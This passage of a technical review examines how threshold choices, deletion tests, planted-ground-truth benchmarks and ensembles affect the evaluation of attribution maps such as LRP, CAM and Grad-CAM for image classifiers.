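Researchers have mostly used grids to find the best setting. Pahde and colleagues, for example, tested 2,592 gamma settings on VGG-13. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a model that locates diseases in chest X-rays, tested 15,390 ways of turning a heatmap into boxes for each disease, varying the blur, two thresholds and two settings for box size. It kept the one that scored best on annotated validation images. The spread of the 15,390 scores would show how much the result depends on this tuning.

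### Localization methods at their best thresholds

The best-known case in which the threshold affected a whole field's results comes from weakly supervised object localization, where a network learns only from class labels and researchers use its maps to draw boxes around objects. Class activation maps (CAM) were the standard method from 2016, and later papers reported large improvements, such as a rise in accuracy from 49.4% to 62.3% on the bird dataset CUB.

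Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that much of this progress was illusory. Papers differed in how they normalized their maps and in whether they tuned the threshold or fixed it, often at 0.2. A fixed threshold can favour a method that merely spreads its scores more widely. In a photograph of a duck, CAM highlighted mainly the face, while two later methods also gave high scores to the body. When each method used its best threshold, the quality of the boxes differed much less.

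Choe and colleagues compared six methods on three networks and three datasets. For each combination, they tried 30 random training settings and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images. For ImageNet and CUB, the score was the percentage of images in which the predicted box overlapped the true box by at least 0.5, at each method's best threshold. For OpenImages, it was the average precision over all thresholds. The table gives CAM's scores and the other methods' differences from them, averaged over the three networks.

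| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| HaS, hides parts of training images | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| CutMix, pastes in parts of other images | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| ADL, erases high-scoring regions in training | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| ACoL, erases them for a second classifier | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
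| SPG, trains on masks it generates itself | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |

The later methods no longer ranked clearly above CAM, and their gains depended on the network. On CUB, HaS gained 5.2 and 4.9 points with two networks and lost 4.4 with the third. A blob at the centre of every image, which needs no network, scored 52.3 overall.

Besides changing the threshold, Choe and colleagues equalized the length of training and scored only the box, whereas many earlier papers also required the predicted class to be correct. Under that older measure, ADL's result on CUB with VGG fell from a reported 52.4 to 39.2 in the new runs, below CAM's 45.8. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the shorter training, which made the classifier worse. When only the box counted, ADL was still 4.6 points ahead of CAM. The study is therefore good evidence that the published ranking depended on unequal test conditions,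 but it does not show how much of the effect came from the threshold.

An extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, evaluated the last training checkpoint instead of the best one, because localization scores fluctuate early in training and a peak may be noise. It also changed how the boxes and birds were scored. HaS went from 0.2 points above CAM to 1.4 below it, and no method beat CAM overall. With maximum normalization instead of min-max, CutMix was 0.2 points ahead of CAM. After all these changes, there was still no clear improvement on CAM from any of these methods, but the order of the other methods changed.

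This no longer holds for newer methods. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* tested at least 180 training settings per method. When both the model and the threshold were chosen on annotated validation images, the transformer method SAT outscored CAM on CUB (90.9 to 69.2) and ImageNet (69.5 to 63.9). Another transformer method, SCM, nearly matched SAT on CUB (90.3) but scored below CAM on ImageNet (61.8). CAM ran on a ResNet-50, so part of the gain may come from the network rather than the localization method.

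### Reversals on chest X-rays

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared CAM, Grad-CAM and a new method called PACE on 984 disease boxes drawn by radiologists. PACE multiplies the CAM map by a map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same part of 1,000 other X-rays. The table shows the share of boxes each method found on a DenseNet-121. The threshold is a fraction of each map's range. "Matched" means Qiu raised the thresholds for CAM and Grad-CAM until their boxes were about as large as PACE's.

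| Required overlap | Threshold | Box drawn around | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Largest component | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| 0.1 | Matched | Largest component | 0.586 | 0.578 | 0.636 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Largest component | 0.141 | 0.123 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | Matched | Largest component | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Component with the highest score | 0.522 | 0.561 | 0.420 |
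| 0.1 | 0.5 | All components | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.440 |

PACE ranks first in three rows and last in the other three. At a threshold of 0.5, CAM's boxes typically had 5.9 times the area of the radiologists' boxes, compared with 1.4 times for PACE. Matching the areas halves PACE's lead over CAM under the loose overlap criterion and turns its deficit into a lead under the strict one. Qiu does not decide which comparison should count, because the dataset has no separate annotated images for choosing the threshold. The design of PACE also relied on the boxes used to score it, so its lead is probably somewhat inflated.

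The largest effect comes from changing how the box is drawn, which a threshold sweep alone would have missed. This change lowers PACE's score by about 0.2 but hardly affects CAM and Grad-CAM. PACE's maps break into several separate parts, so its score depends heavily on which part the box surrounds.

A box drawn around the largest component can grow as the threshold rises. Suppose a mask contains a rectangular block of ten pixels and a diagonal line of nine pixels that touch at the corners. The block is larger, so the box is drawn around it and covers ten pixels. If a higher threshold removes two pixels from the block, the line becomes the largest component, and the box around it covers 81 pixels. Qiu suspects that such a jump explains why 58% of PACE's measurable boxes grew between thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55.

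### Specification curves and multiverse analysis

Psychologists and epidemiologists have a similar problem when they choose which people to exclude, which variables to control for and which statistical model to fit. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* describes multiverse analysis, in which researchers identify all the choices they could justify, run the analysis with each combination and report every result. *Visualizing vastness* stresses the contrast between researchers' preferred estimate and the full range of estimates. A preferred estimate near one end of that range deserves more suspicion than one in the middle.

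A specification curve sorts such results from lowest to highest and shows underneath which choices produced each one. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, for example, plots 576 specifications for each comparison between patients and healthy people. Similar effects across the curve suggest that a finding is robust, while large differences show that it depends on the analysis. Results that stay near zero throughout are also informative.

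For relevance patches, each point on the curve could be the difference in mask area between two models, A and B, under one configuration. If the curve crosses zero, some configurations make model A look more focused and others make model B look more focused. If all the results below zero come from the positive-only rule, the choice of propagation rule is responsible for the reversal.

The pattern is harder to see in a large grid. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) reviews ways to measure the influence of each decision, such as functional analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the results among the decisions and their combinations. Some versions first fit a random forest to the results, which can give misleading answers if the forest fits badly. The combinations matter, as in the small grid above, where switching from the sum to the absolute mean changes the top patch under LRP-0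 but not under the positive-only rule.

Analysts should also remove duplicate configurations. *Assessing the Robustness of Mediation Analysis Results Using Multiverse Analysis* recommends checking whether different decisions lead to the same data situation. For example, LRP-0 and the epsilon rule with a tiny epsilon give nearly the same map, so including both counts one result twice. The paper also advises looking mainly at patterns and effect sizes, because hundreds of significance tests will produce some false positives by chance.

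No one appears to have published a full specification curve for relevance patches, though there were partial applications to attribution maps in 2025 and 2026. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) comes fairly close. It compares models with similar performance by the overlap of their top-ranked features, and repeats the comparison for different numbers of features, using both Integrated Gradients and LRP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists mathematical choices that studies should report, which could help an analyst decide what to vary.

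### Threshold-free cluster enhancement

Brain-imaging researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring voxels with high test statistics. In the older approach, which *The Incremental Cluster Threshold-Free Cluster Enhancement Algorithm for Functional Connectivity Analysis* describes, they apply a threshold and keep clusters larger than those expected by chance. They estimate what chance would produce by shuffling the data many times and recording the largest cluster each time. According to *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, the choice of threshold does not affect the validity of the results but can greatly affect the outcome. A newer method combines all thresholds into one map.

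Threshold-free cluster enhancement replaces the score $R_p$ at each point with

$$\mathrm{TFCE}(p) = \int_0^{R_p} e_p(h)^E\, h^H\, dh,$$

where $e_p(h)$ is the size of the connected component that contains $p$ when the cut-off is $h$. A point therefore gets a high value if its score is high or if it stays part of a large cluster as the cut-off rises. *On the similarities of representations in artificial and brain neural networks* uses $E = 1$ and $H = 2$ and approximates the integral by a sum over small steps.

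The row of eight pixels with scores 1, 5, 4, 2, 3, 6, 1 and 0 shows how this works. With steps of 1, the component around the pixel scoring 5 has 7, 5, 2, 2 and 1 pixels at cut-offs from 1 to 5. Its enhanced value is

$$1 \times 7 + 4 \times 5 + 9 \times 2 + 16 \times 2 + 25 \times 1 = 102.$$

The whole row becomes 7, 102, 77, 27, 45, 122, 7 and 0. Both peaks remain, and the analyst no longer has to decide whether they form one patch or two.

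The method still has settings that can change the result. Squaring the component size as well ($E = 2$) gives the left peak 274 and the right peak 262, which reverses the ranking. The neighbour rule also matters. The enhanced values mean something different from relevance and no longer add up to the logit. Smith and Nichols, who introduced the method, describe them as "the amount of cluster-like local spatial support", as quoted in *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research*.

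An analyst who wants a mask still needs a final cut-off. The software package *VertexWiseR* shuffles the data between people, recomputes the enhanced values and keeps the clusters that exceed chance at a chosen significance level. This suits studies of many people, but a relevance map of a single image has no people to shuffle, so the analyst would need a different null distribution.

### Why a stable result can still be wrong

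A sweep or grid shows only how the result depends on the settings tried. In Qiu's tests, the method of drawing the box made a difference of at most 0.021 for CAM and Grad-CAM, but 0.216 for PACE. If Qiu had tested only CAM and Grad-CAM, the choice of box-drawing method would have looked almost irrelevant.

The settings are also not independent samples. Applying the eight rules from the earlier table to the three-pixel network and cutting each map at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 of its maximum gives 32 configurations, and pixel 1 is in the mask in 22 of them (69%). Adding the gamma rule with values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 raises this to 34 of 44 (77%), because all three keep pixel 1 at every threshold. The network is the same, and the evidence for pixel 1 is no stronger. The percentage depends on which settings the analyst chose, so it is not the probability that pixel 1 matters.

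Qiu reports that, across thirteen methods, the more fragmented a method's masks were, the more its score depended on how the box was drawn (rank correlation of 0.90). Qiu likewise does not count these as thirteen independent cases, because most of the methods reused the same class activation map or the same pretrained network.

A result can also hold at every setting because all of the settings share an error. Qiu tested for this by moving each method's boxes without changing their size. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, a CAM-sized box in a fixed position met the loosest overlap requirement in every case. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so any map that is bright near the middle of the chest can score well under many rules and thresholds, even if it does not respond to the disease.

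## Testing maps by deleting regions and by planted ground truth

A map that stays the same under many settings can still mark the wrong pixels, so analysts also need evidence from outside the map. They can delete the regions the map ranks highest and check whether the prediction score drops sharply. They can also build a task where they know beforehand which pixels the network has to use, then check whether the map marks them.

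### Deleting regions in order

Researchers call the deletion test pixel flipping when it changes single pixels and region perturbation when it changes larger areas. It has four steps.

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by relevance.
2. Replace the top region with a fill, such as grey or random colours, and record the class score.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue for $L$ steps.
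4. Average the resulting curve over many images and compare it with the curve for a random order.

Samek and colleagues, who introduced the version for colour images in 2015, summarize the curve by the area over it:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $f$ is the class score and the angle brackets mean an average over images. A high value means that the score fell quickly. Other papers, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), use the area under the curve, where a low value is good. One can also delete the least relevant regions first, in which case a good map keeps the score high for as long as possible.

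The two orders can favour different maps, even in the three-pixel network. Its output was 3, LRP-0 gave the map (5, −4, 2) and the positive-only rule gave (1, 0, 2). Setting pixels to zero one after another produces these curves:

| Map | Order of deletion | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 deletions | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Most relevant first (1, 3, 2) | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Positive-only | Most relevant first (3, 1, 2) | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
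| LRP-0 | Least relevant first (2, 3, 1) | 3, 7, 5, 0 | 3.75 |
| Positive-only | Least relevant first (2, 1, 3) | 3, 7, 2, 0 | 3.00 |

The positive-only rule scores better than LRP-0 when deletion starts with the most relevant pixels (an AOPC of 2 against 1.75), but LRP-0 scores better when deletion starts with the least relevant. The ranking changes because the effect of deleting pixel 1 depends on which other pixels remain. Deleting it lowers the output by 1 while pixel 2 is still there to counteract it, but by 5 once pixel 2 has been deleted.

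The test uses only the ranking of the pixels. The epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ gave the map (2.5, −2, 1.33), which has the same ranking as LRP-0 and therefore the same curves. A good deletion score thus does not measure whether the relevance scores are in the right proportion, but a threshold set at a fraction of the maximum depends on those proportions.

Samek and colleagues divided images into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and deleted the 100 top-ranked squares, or 15.7% of the image, by filling them with uniformly random colours. They repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They chose random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if destroying it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. The test covered 5,040 images from each of three datasets.

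LRP had a larger area over the curve than gradient maps and deconvolution, an older backward method, on all three datasets. The epsilon rule did slightly better than alpha 2, beta 1, but Samek and colleagues had not tuned either and expected them to perform similarly after tuning. The network used for both SUN397 and MIT Places had been trained on MIT Places. Its gradient maps beat a random order there, at least at first, but did worse than a random order on SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are unreliable on images unlike the training data.

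### The test has settings too

A deletion test requires choosing the size of the regions, what to fill them with, the order of deletion and the number of steps. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds the option of starting from a blank image and putting regions back. Either test can start with the most or the least relevant regions, which makes four versions, and some researchers average them.

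Changing only the fill can reverse which rule does better. Suppose the three pixels have value 0.5 and weights 10, −8 and 4, as in the example for the box rule. With a black fill (0), the positive-only rule does better when the most relevant pixels are deleted first. With a grey fill of 0.4, deleting pixel 1 lowers the output from 3 to 2, as before, but deleting pixel 3 lowers it only to 2.6. LRP-0 then does better, with an average output of 2.25 against 2.4. The two rules tie at a fill of 0.25.

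Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, observed such reversals on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network, by deleting up to 100 single pixels. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input ranked highest if the replacement was the dataset's mean colour, and SHAP ranked highest if the replacements were random colours. When they deleted the least relevant pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last.

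Gradient times input is equivalent to the epsilon rule on this network, and deep Taylor decomposition corresponds to positive-only propagation, so this is partly a comparison of LRP rules. Each method does well under one deletion order and badly under the other, but the pattern is the reverse of the one in the three-pixel example.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that painting the pixels along an edge in the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but does not remove the edge, so methods that highlight edges do worse when the most relevant pixels are deleted first. The same methods do better when the least relevant pixels are deleted first, because they give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and deleting these does little damage. The second is that deleting pixels with negative relevance, which count as evidence against the class, could hardly raise the class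 score because the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the test images. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, the methods with negative scores did better than a random order.

Tomsett and colleagues also used Krippendorff's alpha to check whether the test ranks the methods consistently across images. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is identical on every image and 0 if agreement is at chance level. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48. Without the edge detector, whose rank was fairly constant, the highest was 0.37. A method can therefore have the best average and still be a poor choice for the image a doctor wants to understand. They tested one network on one dataset, and present the result as proof that the tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

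The number of deletion steps can affect how methods rank, because their curves can cross. In an experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the most steeply at first but then stagnated, so a test that stops early would favour it more than one that continues. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, where small changes mislead a network without removing what a person would see as the evidence. It reports that LRP and occlusion did not run into such examples.

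### Tuning LRP with a deletion test

*In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022), a master's thesis at the Technische Universität Berlin, shows how the order of deletion affects the choice of LRP settings. It tested two composites on VGG-16 with 50 photographs of axolotls. Both used the box rule at the input. The first then used gamma in the early layers, epsilon in the later ones and LRP-0 near the output, while the second used a gamma that decreased towards the output. For each composite, the thesis tested 256 settings, combining 16 values of each of two parameters. The deletion test replaced 8 × 8 pixel squares with inpainting, which fills a hole from the surrounding pixels.

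The first composite scored slightly better under both orders. Its area under the curve was 243 against 251 with the most relevant squares first (lower is better), and 629 against 605 with the least relevant first (higher is better). Its best gamma was about 0.27 under the first order but 0.14 under the second, while the best epsilon was about 1.0 under both. The maps from the best settings looked almost the same, so tuning gamma this finely may not change what a reader sees. The values come from one class and one network, so they are a weak basis for a general recommendation.

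Bermúdez Schettino concludes that no setting is best globally and that the evaluation metric and the visualization both have a significant impact. The shift in gamma supports the point about the metric. Visualization can change what people notice but not the deletion score, which is computed from the relevance values rather than the colours. Without a suitable stabilizer in the denominator, the LRP code sometimes concentrated relevance in small patches with scores several orders of magnitude too high, and the plotting settings affected how visible these patches were. The problem appeared on one photograph of a castle but not on another. An analyst who finds a tiny, extremely bright patch should therefore check whether relevance is conserved from layer to layer before interpreting the patch.

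### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with a hundred grey squares in it is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the score falls, the squares may have hidden evidence the network needs, or the network may be reacting to the squares themselves. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls the assumption that original and altered images come from the same distribution one of the "most fatal flaws" of pixel flipping.

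How much a fill disturbs a network depends on the network's training as well as on the image. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured this by deleting regions in random order and averaging the remaining probability of the original class. A high average means the network still recognises what is left of the image. When they filled regions with the mean colour, a standard ResNet-50 quickly lost confidence, but a ResNet-50 trained on more heavily altered images stayed confident even when much of the image was missing. A fill that is harmless for one network can therefore disrupt another, and people cannot tell whether it will by looking at the image.

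Filling deleted regions with natural-looking content is not always better. When Blücher and colleagues used pieces of other training photographs, confidence fell steeply, presumably because the pieces did not fit the rest of the image. Inpainting with a diffusion model, which generates content to match the surroundings, kept confidence highest. But a generator given most of a boat may restore the missing part of the hull, and the score will then stay high even if the network relied on the hull. For vision transformers, it is simpler to leave out the input tokens of the deleted tiles, which gave results close to those with diffusion inpainting.

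The fill also determines which attribution method comes out on top. In one comparison of LRP, Integrated Gradients (IG) and plain gradients, the rankings from best to worst were:

| Fill | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of other photographs | IG, LRP, gradient | LRP, gradient, IG |
| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, gradient, IG | IG, LRP, gradient |

Blücher and colleagues then combined five fills, four numbers of regions (from 25 to 5,000) and the two ResNet-50s into 40 versions of the test, each on 100 ImageNet photographs. They ranked a handful of methods and a random order. Deleting the most relevant regions first gave 17 different rankings, and deleting the least relevant first gave 23. They point out that someone promoting a method could pick the version in which it does best.

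Much of the disagreement arises because the score from random deletion limits how much a map can improve on it, and this limit depends on the deletion order. If random deletion leaves an average probability of 0.2, even a perfect map can improve on it by at most 0.2 when the most relevant regions are deleted first, but by up to 0.8 when the least relevant are deleted first. Deleting the most relevant regions first can then hardly separate good maps from bad ones. If random deletion leaves 0.8, deleting the least relevant regions first has the same problem.

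To fix this, they subtract the average output under the first order from the average under the second. This cancels out the random baseline and reduces the number of different rankings over the 40 versions to 7. The remaining disagreements are among neighbouring and low-ranked methods. In the three-pixel network, the subtraction puts LRP-0 ahead of the positive-only rule with both fills. With a black fill, LRP-0 scores 3.75 − 1.25 = 2.5 and the positive-only rule scores 3 − 1 = 2. With the grey fill that reversed the earlier result, the scores are 0.9 and 0.6.

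On the standard ResNet-50 with 25 regions and a simple inpainting fill, LRP scored 0.35 on this combined measure, plain gradients 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. Gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in a ReLU network, scored only 0.05. The gap between 0.35 and 0.05 indicates how much the propagation rule can matter. Shapley values, which are computed by deleting many combinations of regions, scored 0.47 with the same fill as the test and 0.40 with the least suitable of the other fills. They have an advantage here because they measure the effects of deletion directly.

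Consistency makes the combined measure more useful for comparing methods, but does not make it correct. The measure gives equal weight to finding regions whose removal harms the prediction and regions that can be removed with little effect. An analyst who only wants to know whether one patch is necessary has no reason to weight the two equally.

### Retraining and the shape of the hole

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to retrain the network. In the "remove and retrain" test, researchers grey out the pixels that the map ranks highest in every training image, train a new network on the altered images and measure how much accuracy it loses. Because the new network was trained on images with grey areas, any loss should come from the missing evidence.

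Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the new network can learn the class from the shape of the deleted area. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object and the test deletes it, but the position of the hole still shows which side the object was on. Accuracy therefore stays high, and the good map gets a bad score. When they trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values, it reached almost 80% accuracy for one attribution method, compared with 85% for full images.

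Their analysis splits the class information that remains after deletion into three terms:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $C$ is the class, $x'$ is the image after deletion and $M$ is the mask. The first term is the information about the class in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask adds when $x'$ is already known, and it can offset the second. If the deleted pixels are filled with a uniform grey, the mask can be read off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

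Rong and colleagues therefore use a fill that is hard to notice. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share an edge with the pixel each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing pixels together.

This made the two orders of deletion agree much more closely. With the uniform fill, the rank correlation between the orders was about zero, with or without retraining. One variant of Integrated Gradients ranked worst among the variants when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and best when the least relevant were deleted first. With the new fill, the correlation rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar (a correlation of 0.84 for one order and 0.94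 for the other), so one can skip retraining, which cuts the time for one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. However, all eight methods were versions of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so it is unclear how far this holds for LRP rules.

### Tasks with a known answer

A task with planted ground truth can test maps without deleting regions. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* pairs computer-generated pictures of three to ten geometric objects on a grey surface with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network has to use the sphere's pixels to answer, so relevance should lie there. The dataset contains 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting or comparing. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

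The table shows the average share of relevance that falls on the correct object, both for simple questions the network answered correctly and for the subset where that object covers more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | All objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive-only with box rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| LRP, positive-only in every layer | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
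| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

A composite with epsilon in the last three layers did about as well as the best LRP setting or slightly worse. Using epsilon in all fully connected layers was clearly worse, and using it in every layer did very poorly. Gradient times input also scored low, which fits this result. Its low score may partly reflect how the images were prepared, because the grey background had values well above zero and so received relevance. Shifting the data to put the background near zero would probably have helped.

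These scores are optimistic because the researchers chose each method's settings on the same masks they used to score it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with its tuned settings, but 0.27 with the black reference image that its inventors used.

Another objection is that the network might use more than the object in the question. To test this, the researchers repeated the tuning with only questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02. LRP placed over 90% of its total relevance on objects, and most of the relevance outside the object in the question was on other objects.

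In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim and colleagues went further and controlled how the network reaches its decision. Their images are black, measure 64 × 64 pixels and contain up to three white shapes: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. These shapes combine to make 12 types of image. By changing the labels, they trained networks to follow seven rules, and they used new images of each type to confirm that a network had learned the intended rule. Two rules were simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five were complex, including one where the network had to look at the small box if the large box was present and at the letter otherwise.

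A map passed if more than half of its total score lay on the relevant shapes. On average, most methods passed for the simple rules, including the four versions of LRP, but for the complex rules the average share on relevant shapes was mostly below one half. Only LRP with epsilon passed on every type of image for a complex rule, and only when the network had to check that both boxes were present. Maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every shape in the image under all seven rules, so a reader could not tell from them which rule the network followed.

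The ground truth may be responsible for part of this failure. If the large box is present and the small one is absent, the network's answer depends on that absence, which has no location in the image. Kim and colleagues count only the large box as relevant in this case, so a map that spreads some relevance over the background, where a small box could have been, gets a lower score even though it is arguably correct to do so. Relevance on the letter is still an error, because the letter has no influence on the answer when the large box is present.

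### From planted features to natural ones

Planted shapes are compact, sharply outlined and unrelated to their surroundings. The evidence in a photograph may instead be a texture, a typical background or several cues that can replace one another. Diffuse evidence can be harder for maps to reveal, as with the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' test.

Kim and colleagues moved one step closer to natural images by replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Complex rules were again harder than simple ones, and scores were lower throughout. On the worst type of image, every method scored far below one half, even for the simple rules. They conclude that results with planted ground truth are roughly an upper limit on performance in practice. That seems right for the general level of performance, although the shapes were still artificial.

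Rankings are less likely to carry over. The positive-only rule was best on CLEVR-XAI, but on Pascal VOC photographs it put a smaller share of relevance in the object's box than LRP-0 did. The CLEVR-XAI paper notes that composites had done better in image classification. It suggests, plausibly, that this is because a classifier processes all the important features in an image up to its last layers, whichever class is being explained, whereas the question steers the CLEVR-XAI network towards certain objects early on.

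*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) falls between deletion and planted ground truth. Its artificial birds consist of parts, such as a beak or a wing, that the program can leave out when it draws the picture. Researchers can then compare the output with and without a part, and no grey hole appears in the image. Most measures for evaluating maps were designed for ordinary photographs and may not suit satellite images, so Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) tested ten of them on three remote-sensing datasets.

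### Rejecting a configuration

These tests are better at ruling out configurations than at identifying the best one. If an LRP map does no better than a random order on a network, with several sensible fills and both deletion orders, there is little reason to trust its patches for that network. The gradient maps on SUN397 failed this way under one fill and one order. A rule that fails to highlight a white box on a black background, when the network demonstrably depends on the box, is a poor choice for explaining similar decisions by similar networks.

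Passing is weaker evidence, because maps with quite different patches can all beat a random order. One test is also not enough to judge a rule. LRP-0 came last in one of Tomsett and colleagues' tests and first in another, and its equivalent did badly on CLEVR-XAI and in Blücher and colleagues' comparison. Choosing the top-scoring rule also builds the test's assumptions into the map. A rule tuned on deletion with grey squares favours regions that lower the model's score when replaced by grey, which may include regions where grey is unusual. In Pahde and colleagues' search, different measures had different best gammas, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

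The most direct test of a single patch is to delete it and compare the effect with that of deleting many random areas of the same size and shape. The analyst should choose the fills beforehand and report the results for all of them. If deleting the patch has no more effect than deleting the random areas, the claim that the prediction depends on it fails. The network may still use the patch together with other evidence for the same class, as with the two boats, where deleting one left the prediction unchanged. Deleting everything except the patch can reveal this, although the resulting image is even less familiar to the network.

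## Combining several attribution maps

Several configurations can pass the same tests and still mark different patches. An analyst can combine their maps into an ensemble instead of choosing one. The maps may come from different inputs, methods or trained networks, and each kind of ensemble addresses a different uncertainty.

| What varies | Example | Uncertainty it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The input | LRP on 50 noisy copies of one photograph | How much the map depends on incidental details of the image |
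| The rule or method | LRP-0, the positive-only rule and Integrated Gradients on one network | How much the map depends on the analyst's choice |
| The network | LRP on ten networks trained for the same task | How much the map depends on which weights training happened to produce |

Maps may agree within one kind of ensemble but differ within another. For example, the positive-only rule might return nearly the same map for all 50 noisy copies, while LRP-0 marks a different region and a retrained network relies on a third.

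### The disagreement problem

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they mostly meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought that the scores are not comparable across methods.

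Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features, ranked by absolute value, that two methods have in common. In the three-pixel network, LRP-0 gave the map (5, −4, 2) and the positive-only rule gave (1, 0, 2). With $k = 2$, the top pixels are 1 and 2 for LRP-0, and 3 and 1 for the positive-only rule, so feature agreement is 0.5. Rank agreement also requires a shared feature to have the same position in both rankings. Pixel 1, the only shared pixel, is first for LRP-0 and second for the positive-only rule, so rank agreement is 0.

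Krishna and colleagues then explained the predictions of ResNet-18 on 1,449 Pascal VOC photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on the size of the units. This is plausible, but the two pairs also differ in method. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide segments and fit a linear model to the results, so one would expect them to agree.

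Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad have less in common. Unlike SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by each pixel's distance from a reference value. This difference also seems to matter in another of their experiments, which used tabular data about criminal defendants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but each method in the first pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the second.

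*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they share the same reference input, the same way of altering the input and the same definition of the model's output when features are missing. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and score units of the same size. For LRP, this means checking that both maps start from the same logit before attributing a disagreement to the propagation rules.

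Practitioners seem to have no settled way of dealing with disagreement between explanations. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people said they encountered it at work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no method for resolving it, and two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary heuristics or do not know what to do, is therefore based on 12 people. When participants had to choose between two conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

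Changing the model can also make attribution methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between attribution methods to the training objective, so that the developer can control how much they disagree. Agreement between two methods on a model trained this way partly reflects the objective, so it is weak evidence that either map is right.

### Combining maps adds more choices

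With an ensemble, the analyst no longer has to choose one map but must choose how to combine them. The table shows several ways to combine the LRP-0 map (5, −4, 2) with the positive-only map (1, 0, 2).

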